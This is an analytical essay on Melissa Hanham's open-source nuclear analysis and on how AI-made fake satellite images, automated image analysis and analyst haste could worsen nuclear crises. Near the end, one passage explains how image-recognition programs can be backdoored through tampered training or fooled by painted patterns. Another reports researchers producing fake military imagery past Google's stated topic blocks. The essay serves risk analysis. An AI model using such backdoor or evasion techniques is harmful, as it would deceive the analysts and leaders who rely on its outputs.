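# Melissa Hanham on AI, disinformation and escalation risk in nuclear crises

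## Hanham's work and the terms of the question

Melissa Hanham analyses nuclear weapons and missile programmes, mainly those of North Korea and China, using material that anyone can view or buy: commercial satellite images, state media photographs, video, maps and social media posts. She has also written about the ethics of this work and the risk that a government will use nuclear weapons because it is mistaken or deceived. Outside analysts can lower that risk by correcting false stories or raise it by publishing them. AI affects the problem because it makes convincing false pictures easier to produce, and because software can now do some of the searching that analysts used to do by eye.

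Hanham worked at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, in the mid-to-late 2010s. According to the biography in *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (2018), by Hanham, Jeffrey Lewis and other colleagues, she studied North Korea's weapons, the networks it uses to buy parts abroad, and China's nuclear posture, meaning the forces it fields and how it might use them. She had earlier worked for the International Crisis Group in Seoul and Beijing. Between 2015 and 2017 she wrote for Arms Control Wonk, a blog that Lewis founded. Her author page there, *Melissa Hanham*, lists 18 posts, several of them guides that readers could follow with free software.

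By the summer of 2020, when Hanham and Jaewoo Shin published *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, she was deputy director of Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the foundation One Earth Future that works to reduce nuclear risk. She also ran its Datayo project, a software platform where "regular folks", in the words of Open Nuclear Network's *Melissa Hanham Interviewed by Arms Control Wonk*, can try open-source data analysis. Her current post is less clear. The Carnegie Endowment's undated profile *Melissa Hanham* describes her expertise but gives no job title, and her page at Arms Control Wonk still lists her Monterey title.

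### How an open-source analyst works

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is analysis built on publicly or commercially available information. Both government agencies and hobbyists do it, which is why Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, questions using one term for both. The two groups work under different conditions. In a paper on the ethics of satellite imagery, Open Nuclear Network describes government image analysts who train for several months and then work under a two-person system, so that nothing leaves the agency before a standard quality check. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, says in slides on the U.S. Department of Energy's website (2023) that peer review is mandatory and formal inside the agencies but voluntary and informal outside them, where work also moves faster. Anyone can take part in the work outside the agencies. When Hanham's team at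 CNS posted satellite images of a bombed Syrian research centre for comment, nearly 30 of the annotations came from one user who claimed to be a junior in high school.

Much of the work starts with finding out where a picture was taken. In 2013 Lewis noticed a North Korean propaganda video that showed launchers carrying intercontinental missiles in an oddly shaped building. Wyoming Public Media (2014) reported that he and a team of students modelled the building, read defectors' descriptions of the place where North Korea supposedly made the launchers, and searched Google Earth for a match. They then bought a few satellite photographs for several hundred dollars and found the buildings. Arms Control Wonk's guide *North Korean WMD* lists the resulting report, which Lewis, Hanham and Amber Lee published in February 2014. A note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What One Photo Tells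 Us About North Korea’s Nuclear Program* (2017), describes how experts used a single North Korean image from March 2016 to identify the exact location and find clues to a weapon's range and Kim Jong Un's relations with his military.

The next step is measurement, which Hanham demonstrates in Arms Control Wonk's *Back of the Envelope on the DPRK’s New SLBM* (2015). The state news agency of North Korea (DPRK) had just released its first pictures of a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), rising out of the sea. With only water and sky around it, nobody could tell how big it was. Then a research assistant, Dave Schmerler, found an image showing the missile and a ship together, and located the same ship at Sinpo, on North Korea's east coast. Hanham measured the ship in Google Earth and got about 10.03 metres from the stern to the cabin.

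She loaded a screenshot into Web Plot Digitizer, a free program for reading distances off an image, marked the stretch from stern to cabin as though it were the scale bar on a map, and typed in 10.03 metres. The rest is proportion:

missile length = 10.03 m × (missile length in pixels ÷ stern-to-cabin length in pixels)

She repeated this several times. The results varied slightly, but all were about 9 metres long and 1.5 metres in diameter, which suggested to her that North Korea was working from the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile of the 1960s. A sharper photograph, without the ship, allowed a partial check. The missile in it measured 90.64 by 14.95 pixels, a ratio of 6.06 to 1, which is close to the 6 to 1 ratio of her estimate. This supported the proportions but could not confirm the size, since a missile 12 metres long and 2 metres wide also has a ratio of 6 to 1.

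Hanham acknowledged the weaknesses in her figures and told readers, "Please don't set your ballistic missile defense to it". She was measuring a screenshot of a video of a still image, where small pixel errors add up. She also did not know how far the ship and the missile were from the camera or which way they faced, and the resulting error can be large. The formula assumes that both are equally far away. If the missile was a tenth farther off than the ship, its true length was 9.9 metres. If the ship was turned 30 degrees away from side-on, its 10.03 metres looked about 13 percent shorter in the picture, and the missile was really about 7.8 metres long. Hanham invited readers to send in their own measurements so that she could perhaps average them. Averaging would reduce the error from imprecise clicking, but not the error from distance and angle, which everyone who used that screenshot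 would share.

Analysts also compare images of one place from different dates. Some comparisons in *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. North Korea tested a nuclear device under Mount Mantap, at its Punggye-ri site, in September 2017. Hanham and colleagues, working with the satellite operator Airbus, compared radar images from 26 August and 6 September and saw that about 85 acres of the mountain had dropped by several metres. They could not give an exact depth because trees of different heights covered the slope.

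The following May, North Korea blew up the site's tunnel entrances in front of invited journalists, who could not go inside. Radar images from before and after clearly showed wrecked buildings and disturbed ground at two entrances. Trees again prevented accurate measurement of an explosion deeper in the tunnels. The images therefore supported the journalists' account but did not show whether North Korea could use the tunnels again, which was the question that mattered most to other governments.

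Sometimes the images supply even less of the evidence. In July 2018 CNS researchers located a suspected uranium enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Four satellite images from 2002 to 2008 showed a large hall being built, with roads and smaller buildings around it, but they could not show what was inside. A defector said the hall held enrichment equipment, and an intelligence source of the journalist Ankit Panda confirmed it. A reader who sees a sharp satellite photograph labelled as an enrichment plant, with no doubt expressed, may not realise that the label depends on what two people said.

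### Her texts, and where AI comes into them

Most of what Hanham published up to 2018 is about how to get an answer right. This work includes the launcher report of 2014, the missile post of May 2015, and Arms Control Wonk's *How Tall Is That Gantry?* (2015), which is about measuring structures in Google Earth. Arms Control Wonk's *Announcing Geo4Nonpro!* (2016) introduced a website where invited experts could annotate satellite images of weapons sites, and the 2018 report describes the website's second version.

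The 2020 essay with Shin considers what an analyst should do with a finding. Hanham recalls studying a photograph of a purported nuclear warhead and making a realistic estimate of its size, then deciding not to publish her measurements because she feared revealing too much about weapons design. Hanham and Shin also describe a workshop that Open Nuclear Network held with the Stanley Center, a policy foundation, where they heard that analysts feel pressure to be accurate, fast and newsworthy at once, and that these demands can conflict. The workshop led to a separate publication, *The Gray Spectrum*. The Federation of American Scientists also warns newcomers, in *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*, against the temptation to be first at the expense of accuracy.

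These texts deal with open-source analysis in general, not AI. The 2018 report mentions automation in only one sentence, which reports that CNS had invited 526 experts to the website, 237 had joined, and the team judged this sample too small for machine-learning programs that could take over the analysis. Others argue directly that AI adds to nuclear danger. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Herb Lin, a former member of its Science and Security Board, writes that AI could raise the risk of escalation by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts and leaving leaders less time to decide. In their essays, Hanham and Lin both worry about error and deception, but her evidence comes from the practice of analysis, and it would be wrong to attribute his claims to her.

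### The terms

*Misinformation* is false information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. *Disinformation* is misinformation spread in order to deceive. North Korea presented its 2015 missile pictures as showing Kim watching a launch from a submarine, but Hanham concluded that the missile had come from an underwater platform. If the state news agency knew that, it was spreading disinformation, and a foreign newspaper that repeated the story in good faith was spreading misinformation. A misleading account of a real launch can deceive people without a fake picture.

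*Synthetic imagery*, commonly called "deepfakes", means pictures or video that AI has generated or altered, including false satellite images. *Automated analysis* is the use of software, usually machine learning, to find or classify objects and events in data. For example, a program that counts vehicles at a missile base can miscount them even when the images are genuine.

*Verification* has two meanings that are easy to confuse, partly because Hanham works on both. For an analyst, it means checking that a piece of evidence is authentic and shows what somebody says it shows, as Schmerler did when he found the ship at Sinpo. *Treaty verification* means checking that states obey an agreement. Governments do much of it with what diplomats call national technical means, chiefly their own satellites and other sensors. Trajectory Magazine's *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*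 describes how imagery and trade data from outside governments have also come to influence this work, as have public claims of "varying degrees of accuracy and truthfulness". People checking a treaty have an agreed text to judge against, but an analyst who posts a finding online usually has no such text and no agreed procedure for what happens next. One remedy is *red teaming*, which means asking people outside the analysis to look for errors in it and for other explanations.

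*Public attribution* means saying publicly what happened and who did it. It requires more evidence than describing an image, such as "There is a fresh burn mark on this test stand", because a statement like "Iran tested a missile engine here last week" attributes an act to a state, which may have to answer for it. *Escalation* is a move to a more dangerous level of conflict, whether by a government's intent or by mistake. A *nuclear crisis* is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and leaders fear that fighting may start or spread.

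### Why a nuclear crisis is sensitive to bad information

Open Nuclear Network's *Kim Jung Un Bolsters Nuclear Threat to U.S. as Trump Talks Stall* reproduces what Hanham told Bloomberg about a North Korean missile attack on South Korea. She said the defenders would have only "between seconds and minutes" to decide whether the payload was conventional, nuclear or some other weapon of mass destruction. That is also why she objected when the Trump administration played down missiles that could not reach the American mainland. In Open Nuclear Network's *Missiles Like These Will Start the War*, she tells Reuters that these are the missiles that will start the war.

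Careful outside analysis cannot keep up with that. Hanham's team published its radar comparison of Mount Mantap on 13 September 2017, well over a week after the test, which was quick for the field. Analysts are therefore unlikely to help anyone judge a missile in flight. They influence events, for better or worse, in the days and hours beforehand, when officials and the public are forming a view of what the other side is up to.

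They form it on incomplete evidence. Nobody can see from outside what kind of warhead a missile carries, and governments hold back much of what they know. When Russia said that it did not have to share data on a nuclear blast, Hanham told ABC News that this was "a terrible precedent" (Open Nuclear Network, *Russia Says It Does Not Have to Share Data on Nuclear Blast*). She argued that the information was for the safety of the whole world. When governments withhold information, people may guess, and a confident wrong guess can circulate for some time before anyone can disprove it.

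A leader who expects a first strike on his nuclear forces may prefer to use them before he loses them, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to strike even sooner. A false report can push either of them to act without fully convincing him, if it makes an attack seem likely enough that waiting seems riskier than striking. Precautions make this worse because, in a satellite image, launchers moved out of their garages for protection look much like launchers being prepared to fire.

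Past false alarms are some evidence on the other side. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises an article in which Erin Dumbacher recalls that false signals from early-warning systems have repeatedly brought the world close to catastrophe since the Cold War. None of those alarms ended in a nuclear launch, so one false signal is evidently not enough to cause one. The greater danger is probably a false report that reaches leaders who already expect an attack and have no time to check it.

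## How outside analysts' claims can worsen a nuclear crisis

The argument is that outside analysts, who can now see things that once only states could see, can make a nuclear crisis worse. They feel pressure to be fast, accurate and newsworthy at once, and their evidence is often ambiguous. Leaders and publics may act on what these analysts publish, so a wrong claim, or a correct one published at a bad moment, can help push a crisis towards war.

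This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Hanham states the parts about pressure and ambiguity outright, but she raises the parts about leaders and war mainly as questions to readers in *Setting Your Moral Compass*, a 2022 workbook of ethics exercises that draws on her interviews with 25 open-source analysts.

### What outsiders can see, and the pressure to publish it

Access to detailed satellite images has changed since 1987, when a research office of the U.S. Congress studied whether news organisations might run their own satellites. According to the study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Newsgathering From Space*, the sharpest civilian images then came from the French satellite SPOT, whose pixels each covered a square of ground 10 metres across. A missile 17 metres long would have spanned less than two pixels. The United States and the Soviet Union held a "virtual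 monopoly" on much sharper images.

Three decades later, university students could look at images with 70-centimetre pixels and get new ones of some sites every day. In *The Gray Spectrum*, Open Nuclear Network's summary of the 2019 ethics workshop, the organisers describe analysts as having capabilities that "not long ago were exclusive to states". Hanham herself writes in the workbook that nongovernmental analysts are increasingly playing "an active role during an ongoing conflict".

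The wording about pressure is Hanham and Shin's. The workshop's organisers added that there may be "perverse incentives" to publish quickly instead of after a thorough review. Analysts whom the Stanley Center interviewed described the same pressure and said it grows once a newsworthy image is circulating and everyone wants an explanation. These are accounts of how the work feels and do not measure how often haste leads to a mistake.

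### The objects at Sunan

Hanham's main example of ambiguous evidence is a case called "DPRK Missile Image", set in August 2017. Its characters are fictional, but the events are real, and a real analyst, whom she does not name, faced the same choice. North Korea had tested two intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in July. The American president had promised "fire and fury" in response to further threats, and leaks from the White House suggested that he was ready to authorise a preemptive strike. North Korean state media reported that the army would strike first if it saw signs of American provocation. North Korea then fired three short-range missiles.

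Jungho and Olivia, two graduate students who monitor North Korea for a professor, have become minor celebrities on campus by explaining the July tests on television and radio. While Olivia works on the short-range launches, Jungho goes through the latest satellite images and sees dark objects on a pale airstrip at Sunan, Pyongyang's international airport. The strip lies away from the civilian runways, towards an area that analysts presume to be military. He thinks North Korea may be preparing another ICBM launch. They compare the image with an earlier one and confirm that the objects are new, then search other companies' catalogues for a sharper picture from the same day but find none.

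Jungho knows that the objects could be something else, such as containers left there before construction work. He and Olivia have occasionally seen dark boxes on an airstrip before. Another image might settle the question, but by the time it arrives the missile may have gone. "There is never perfect information," Hanham writes. Olivia doubts that they have enough expertise to judge and wants to bring in their professor. Jungho agrees, but he expects other groups to report the same objects within hours and wants to be first. He wonders what will happen if they are wrong and the president carries out the rumoured strike, and also what will happen if they are right.

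At 5:57 a.m. on 29 August, North Korea launched a Hwasong-12 from Sunan. It flew over the Japanese island of Hokkaido and fell into the Pacific after travelling about 2,700 kilometres. People in Japan received phone alerts four minutes after the launch. The real analyst had chosen not to publish. Someone else published shortly afterwards, and the analyst later said they would make the same decision again.

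The Hwasong-12 is an intermediate-range missile that can reach the American bases on Guam but not the American mainland. A headline announcing an imminent ICBM launch would have correctly predicted a launch but named the wrong type of missile, at a time when ICBM tests were the main reason for the talk of a strike.

### What a 1.4-metre error leaves open

Jungho measures the objects to learn more. He allows for shadows, which can make an object look longer than it is, and averages several measurements. But with 70-centimetre pixels, he may misplace each end of an object by up to one pixel, so his figure could be as much as 1.4 metres (2 × 0.7) too long or too short.

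How much this matters depends on what else the object could be. CSIS's *Hwasong-12 (KN-17)*, an entry in the Washington think tank's missile database, gives the Hwasong-12's length as 17.4 metres. 38 North's *A Quick Technical Analysis of the Hwasong-12* (2017), which is based on photographs, gives about 15.7 metres. CSIS's *Hwasong-14 (KN-20)* gives 19.8 metres for the ICBM that North Korea had tested in July. A standard 40-foot shipping container is 12.2 metres long, and a 20-foot one is 6.1 metres.

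| Object | Length | Possible measurements with a 1.4 m error |
|---|---|---|
| 40-foot container | 12.2 m | 10.8 to 13.6 m |
| Hwasong-12 (38 North) | 15.7 m | 14.3 to 17.1 m |
| Hwasong-12 (CSIS) | 17.4 m | 16.0 to 18.8 m |
| 40-foot and 20-foot containers, end to end | 18.3 m | 16.9 to 19.7 m |
| Hwasong-14 (CSIS) | 19.8 m | 18.4 to 21.2 m |

A measurement of 12 metres would have ruled out both missiles. A measurement of 17 metres would have ruled out the ICBM, but not two containers placed end to end, because a gap of less than a pixel between them might not show. At 18.5 metres, the object could have been the intermediate-range missile, the ICBM or the two containers. The published lengths of the Hwasong-12 also differ by 1.7 metres, which is more than the largest error from the pixels, so even an analyst who measured the object perfectly would have had to decide which published length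 to compare it with.

Width would not have helped much. ISO (1995), the international standard for freight containers, sets a width of 2.44 metres, and CSIS gives the Hwasong-12's diameter as 1.65 metres. The difference of about 0.8 metres is barely more than one pixel. The CSIS figure is also for a bare missile. If North Korea had left the missile on its truck or under a cover, Jungho would have been measuring the truck or the cover.

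He could safely have published only that new objects of roughly a certain size had appeared on an airstrip at Sunan. The image was genuine and he had measured it carefully, but he could not tell from it whether North Korea was preparing a test, an attack or a building site.

### From a published claim to a leader's decision

Nothing in the Sunan case shows that a president would have acted on the students' finding. Hanham asks whether publishing it could "feed the arguments of those wanting to make a preemptive strike". In her teaching notes for the case, she warns that others may use an analyst's data for political ends, and advises writing so that "even an extreme actor could not manipulate it". Her precautions are sensible, but evidence that leaders react to what they read has to come from other sources.

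The Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* describes two incidents in which false information online may have raised tensions between states. It summarises an October 2017 roundtable on social media and nuclear crises, co-chaired by Herb Lin. Hanham was not among the listed participants. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, apparently responding to a false news story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, wrote on Twitter that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". In May 2017 hackers reportedly planted inflammatory remarks by the emir of Qatar on the website of the state news agency. Qatar denied the remarks, but its neighbours cut diplomatic ties and closed air and land routes.

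Both cases are weaker evidence than they look. The roundtable's summary mentions no military move after the Pakistani minister's tweet, and Qatar's neighbours had older quarrels with it and may have wanted a pretext. Both cases also began with an invented story, whereas Hanham worries mostly about honest mistakes by analysts. They do show that officials sometimes respond in public before anyone has checked the facts.

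The roundtable's organisers thought that bad information would do most of its harm early in a crisis. People under stress take in little that contradicts what they already believe, so a leader with perhaps four minutes to decide would rely heavily on impressions formed over the preceding days or weeks. The objects at Sunan appeared in such a period, after a month of threats but before any attack.

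Accurate claims can also do harm. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis with today's technology. Open-source analysts publish satellite pictures of the Soviet missile sites on 12 October 1962, four days before President Kennedy actually learned of them. Millions of people see the pictures, and Pentagon officials who want an invasion leak the plan for one. Kennedy loses the days he actually spent deliberating in private before he announced a blockade. This is only a thought experiment, and Jablanski and colleagues acknowledge that the causal mechanisms need more study.

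The Office of Technology Assessment had used the same example in 1987, asking how Kennedy would have managed without his six days. It listed five ways in which news organisations with high-resolution satellite images could complicate American security and foreign policy. They could:

- disclose American military operations and so lose troops the advantage of surprise;
- reveal things that a foreign government considers sensitive, and provoke it to retaliate against the U.S. government;
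- supply intelligence to countries without reconnaissance satellites;
- reveal facts about an unfolding crisis and make it harder for leaders to act calmly;
- misread an image in a way that starts a crisis.

Only the last of these requires a mistake. The Office's example of such a mistake was the misreading of a SPOT image of the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. Several television networks said the image showed a drill site and that the Soviet Union was preparing to resume testing. The Office quotes an expert who objected that the layout and the cable scars on the ground marked it as an instrument site, of a kind found at every nuclear proving ground. The Office did not report that this mistake had caused a crisis, and it expected the problems on its list to be manageable.

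### Objections

If one analyst keeps quiet, another may well publish, a possibility Hanham raises as a question. This happened at Sunan, so the real analyst's silence did not keep the objects secret for long. Silence can still delay disclosure, and it leaves journalists with one fewer expert to cite as confirmation. That matters because two analysts reading the same image can easily make the same mistake.

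But the objection may be a better argument for publishing carefully than for publishing fast. Hanham also asks whether the students could be more accurate and responsible than whoever would publish instead. If they could, keeping quiet might leave the public with a worse account. The Sunan case cannot settle this because she does not report what the other person wrote or whether anyone in government noticed.

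A president also has far better images than two students do. Some participants in the 1987 study argued that the media could never match the superpowers' intelligence services, and the Stanley Foundation summary makes a similar point about open-source work today. This is a good reason to doubt that an American president would order a strike because of a few dark pixels on a commercial image.

Governments can check outside claims against their own intelligence, but this does less to protect leaders from public pressure. A leader whose own analysts are unconvinced may still have to answer to a frightened public and an angry legislature, perhaps before he has decided what to do. Some governments also lack good satellites. North Korea had no working reconnaissance satellite in 2017, so a public report that outsiders had found its missile could have told its leaders something they didn't know,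 and might have given them a reason to launch early.

The best-supported objection is that public analysis can calm a crisis by exposing an empty threat. In *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, Withorne checked Russia's nuclear threats against images of Gadzhiyevo, the home port of Northern Fleet submarines that carry nuclear missiles. On 23 February 2022, the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of the fleet's seven operational submarines were in port. By 26 February, radar images suggested that only two remained. Withorne notes that so many usually leave together only for nuclear forces exercises.

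In October 2022, amid Russian talk of a "dirty bomb" in Ukraine, only one or two of the submarines were in port. When the threats picked up again in March 2023, Hanham counted three or four, a normal number, and she argues that this helped to discredit the threats. The submarines are well over 100 metres long, so she could count them even in blurry images that would have been useless at Sunan.

On two of the three occasions, however, the images Withorne used made the threat look more serious, and publishing them at the time might have added to the alarm. The October departures coincided with a nuclear exercise, so the empty berths had a routine explanation. A full port is not proof of safety either, since Russia also has nuclear missiles on land and on aircraft. Withorne makes a good case that outsiders can check one visible part of a threat, but she does not show that doing so calmed any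 leader or member of the public.

Sherwood and Withorne (2024), in *How nongovernmental entities are tailoring their outreach to address nuclear escalation*, studied nearly 3,000 tweets that 30 Western experts, think tanks and open-source accounts posted during the same war, in three periods of heightened nuclear rhetoric between February 2022 and June 2023. Open-source accounts, which mostly passed on large amounts of real-time information, wrote nearly all of the 30 posts that drew the most reaction. As more information appeared, fewer posts tried to assess its implications, and experts could not check it all in time. This fits Hanham's worry about speed. Some experts, however, interpreted President Putin's statements in ways meant to ease public anxiety.

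Sherwood and Withorne conclude that escalation follows from what governments say and do, while outsiders shape how the public understands it. Their method makes the first half of that conclusion likely, because they picked their three periods by looking for peaks in official rhetoric and would have missed a scare that began with an outside analyst. Likes and replies are also a poor guide to what leaders noticed. They quote Heather Williams, a nuclear policy scholar, as advising people to stop tweeting during crises, but they disagree. They think experts should post less in general and log in when a crisis comes to explain it.

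Hanham has published calming analysis herself. After North Korea paraded a very large new ICBM in October 2020, Hanham, Frank and colleagues (2020) wrote in *North Korea's New ICBM and Transport Truck* that the parade, which is held every five years, did not indicate a greater risk of conflict. They estimated, partly from a satellite image with 50-centimetre resolution, that the missile was slightly over 26 metres long, and they identified the distortions that could make this figure wrong.

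Hanham and her colleagues worried more about the missile itself. It probably could not travel with its fuel on board, so it would need a convoy of fuel trucks and might have to stand in the open for hours before launch. They thought this raised the risk of war, because the United States might see the missile as both a greater threat to the mainland and an easier target. If they were right, a government that can watch a missile closely may be tempted to attack it.

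## Fabricated images and automated analysis

Hanham appears to have said very little in public about AI. Her closest involvement with it was at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), through the annotations that users left on the Geo4Nonpro website. The annotations marked things like launch pads and burn scars, and software that recognises objects in pictures usually learns from examples that people have labelled in this way. There were few annotations, and an image of a bombed site at Homs, in Syria, had only one. CNS's *Geo4Nonpro Project* (2020) mentions that the team looked into machine-learning uses for the annotations between 2018 and 2020, when the project ended, but gives no results.

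Hanham and colleagues also considered using an automatic test to keep bots off the website. They decided to vet applicants themselves because they thought this would be more thorough, but expected they would have to reconsider if traffic grew.

Asked in the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Dilemmas, From North Korea to Iran* (2018) how likely a country was to launch a nuclear weapon on purpose, Hanham said she worried most about accidents, and the ones she described did not involve AI. She imagined North Korea watching American forces hold a joint exercise through sensors on its mountain peaks. The picture is a little fuzzy, and North Korea, which has long said it expects a war to begin under cover of an exercise, mistakes the exercise for an attack and decides to fight. She also imagined the reverse, in which North Korea fires a nuclear-armed missile as a test and the United States, Japan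 or South Korea thinks war has begun.

Other people have supplied the evidence on what AI adds to this danger. It concerns four failures: people believe a fake image, people dismiss a real one, software misreads a real image, and there is more material than anyone can check.

### Believing a false image

Governments were faking satellite evidence before AI made it easy. Puccioni and Ashdown, in *Raising standards*, recall that Russia's defence ministry used satellite images in July 2014 to blame Ukraine for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the images were taken before the day of the crash and that the ministry had altered them.

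In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Herb Lin writes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, take much less expertise to use than earlier tools for producing false content. He expects this to increase the number of people and groups who might try to produce it.

On 30 July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place, type what they wanted to see there and receive a picture of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), researchers produced fake bomb craters and nuclear power plants within a few hours, although Google had said that it blocked harmful topics. The article includes a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one, as a test of whether readers can tell them apart. Google also said that people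 could check a doubtful image for a hidden watermark, but researchers quickly showed that this did not always work, and few people who come across a picture online would try it. Google withdrew the feature the next day while it worked on better safeguards.

The silo was a demonstration, and no decision-maker acted on it. It matters to analysts because many of them use Google Earth to check other pictures. Hanham used it to measure the length of the ship at Sinpo. The article quotes the technology researcher Henk van Ess, who objected that Google had put the means of faking pictures "inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". The feature made new pictures without altering the map that everyone sees, so it could have deceived someone who received a screenshot but not an analyst who opened the map herself.

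A false image can also hide a real site. The Federation of American Scientists once bought a picture of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands from a Dutch company and found that it had been doctored. Mapping companies usually blur secret sites, which draws attention to them, but a government could ask a company to cover a new missile silo with a convincing image of a field. Hanham expects such an image to mislead outside analysts but not another country's military intelligence.

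The best-known recent military fake comes from the 2026 Iran war. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that the Tehran Times, an English-language Iranian daily, posted a false satellite image that appeared to show a destroyed American radar base in Qatar.

Such a picture could reach a leader if other accounts copied it without saying where it came from and reporters asked ministries for comment. A duty officer with no image of the base from that day might write "reported destroyed, not confirmed" in the morning summary, and whoever briefs the president might then leave out "not confirmed."

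The United States would have been the hardest government to fool, because it could ask the people at the base. Iran's leaders and neighbouring governments had less information. An Iranian commander who thought the Americans had lost a radar might have taken a risk he would otherwise have avoided. There is no sign that any leader acted on the picture.

Leaders may also knowingly use fakes. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises an article by Polina Sinovets on the "dirty bomb" scare of October 2022, when Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from southern Kherson across the Dnipro River. Sinovets argues that President Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to claim that Ukraine was about to set off a radioactive bomb. The claim would have justified a Russian tactical nuclear strike in advance, and she thinks it was meant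 to frighten Ukraine and its allies into letting the troops escape.

If she is right, Moscow used the false story to support a nuclear threat, but nobody there believed it. Exposing it could have reduced Putin's support abroad without changing his own view of the situation. It is also hard to tell whether Ukraine's allies were worried about the story or about Russia's actual nuclear arsenal.

### Dismissing a true image

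Once people know that satellite images can be faked, an official can call a genuine one fake. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a government whose forces have hit a school instead of a missile base. The government could generate an image with suspicious tunnels under the ruins, or one in which the school is still standing. It could also claim that the genuine image is AI-generated.

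In a nuclear crisis, dismissing a real image as fake would do most harm when the image is reassuring. Suppose a government threatens to use nuclear weapons, and an outside analyst publishes an image of its missile submarines tied up in port as usual. The government says the image is a deepfake. Newspapers then describe the evidence as disputed. An official preparing a briefing has no time to settle the dispute and leaves the image out, so the leader hears about the threat without learning of a reason to doubt it.

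No leader is publicly known to have made a nuclear decision this way, but such a case would be hard to detect because leaders rarely disclose which evidence they ignored.

A satellite company can expose a fake image, or support a real one, by releasing another picture of the same place. According to SpaceNews, the American company Vantor exposed a faked image of an airport in Niger with one its satellite took on the same day. This only works if someone has a second picture and is willing to release it. In the spring of 2026, another company, Planet, withheld its images of the Middle East after a request from the Trump administration, which left outsiders with fewer pictures to compare with the fakes.

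Some images mix real and invented details. Vantor also found that somebody had used an AI program to add colour to one of its black-and-white pictures. The buildings and roads in such a picture may all be real, but the colours are guesses. They could mislead an analyst looking for scorched ground near a missile test stand. If she later learns that the colours were added, she may also dismiss the accurate parts of the picture.

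### Software that misreads a true image

Analysts have good reasons to use software. Stanford FSI's *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility* describes a study of an Iranian site in which a program from the company Orbital Insight counted vehicles in 84 satellite images taken from May 2018 to May 2021, or about one every 13 days. The researchers also observed a ninefold increase in vehicles over three months at a new construction site, which they took as a sign of much greater activity.

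Some counting errors don't affect a figure like that. If a program misses a third of the vehicles in every image, the increase is still ninefold. But if it mistakes building materials for trucks, the error grows as construction goes on and the increase looks larger than it was. The ratio also leaves out the scale, since two vehicles becoming 18 and 20 becoming 180 are both ninefold increases. These problems would matter little in a study that researchers spend months on, but they could matter a good deal if the number went into a briefing without the images.

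Rare events are even harder for software. A program that checked 1,000 missile garages every day and wrongly reported an open door at 1 percent of them would produce 10 false alarms a day. If a launcher really left its garage once every 10 days, and the program always detected it, analysts would receive about 100 false alarms for each true one. They would probably learn to ignore most alarms in peacetime, then start to take them seriously again in a crisis, even though the program would be no more accurate.

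Even simple automation has caused a scare. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Schmerler recalled that a British earthquake-alert system failed to report what he believed was North Korea's latest nuclear test, then reported it about a week late. For half an hour, until they worked out what had happened, analysts feared that North Korea had carried out a seventh test. Nothing indicates that a government acted on the alert, and as far as Schmerler's account goes, the system did not use machine learning. But the signal was real and only its timing was wrong, so nobody could have found the error by studying the signal more closely.

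An opponent can also cause errors deliberately. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) deals with attacks on AI that analyses satellite images. The studies it cites include work on patterned patches that make a detector overlook an object, and on "backdoors". To create a backdoor, an attacker tampers with a program's training so that it behaves normally until a particular mark appears. Such a program might count trucks correctly for years but ignore any truck with a certain shape painted on its roof.

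An attacker needs access to the program or its training images to plant a backdoor, but using a patch requires access only to the truck, and a state can paint its own trucks. The pattern must be visible from space, however. In an image with 70-centimetre pixels, like the one of the objects at Sunan, a truck 2.5 metres wide is less than four pixels across, so any fine pattern would blur away. Sharper images would preserve more of the pattern, but they would also show the analyst more detail.

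Russia has used a similar method against radar. Hanham and colleagues report that Airbus images indicated radar-reflecting paint on the roofs of missile shelters in Kaliningrad, which stopped the radar from showing whether there were missiles inside. The analysts knew that the roofs were blocking their view, so they turned to images taken from a low angle, which showed whether the garage doors had opened. But a program that had learned to overlook a painted truck would report an empty road, and an official reading its report would have no reason to check again.

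### More than anyone can check

According to Stanford HAI's seminar announcement *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons*, high-resolution satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day, and a human analyst can look at only a tiny fraction of this. The shortage of analysts is an old problem. Puccioni and Ashdown counted nearly 50 commercial high-resolution satellites in 2019 and expected more than 200 within about two years, while there were still few established analysts outside government.

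Fabricated images add to analysts' work because genuine pictures have to be checked too. The New York Times counted more than 110 fakes in two weeks of the Iran war, or about eight a day. If one suspicious picture in ten is fake, finding those eight means checking about 80 pictures a day. At two hours a picture, that would keep 20 people busy for eight hours each, whereas checking the fakes alone would take 16 hours of work, which a small team could manage. The one-in-ten and two-hour figures are guesses, but they show why genuine pictures may take up most of the time. The newspaper's count does not measure how many people were deceived or show that any leader acted on a fake.

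A discussion with Kelly Ihme and Michael Moore in War Room, a U.S. Army War College publication, presents AI as both essential for sorting public information and a source of the "AI slop" that makes sorting harder. A program that discards obvious rubbish would save analysts a lot of time, but it might also discard the only genuine video of a missile convoy because the video was shaky and came from a new account.

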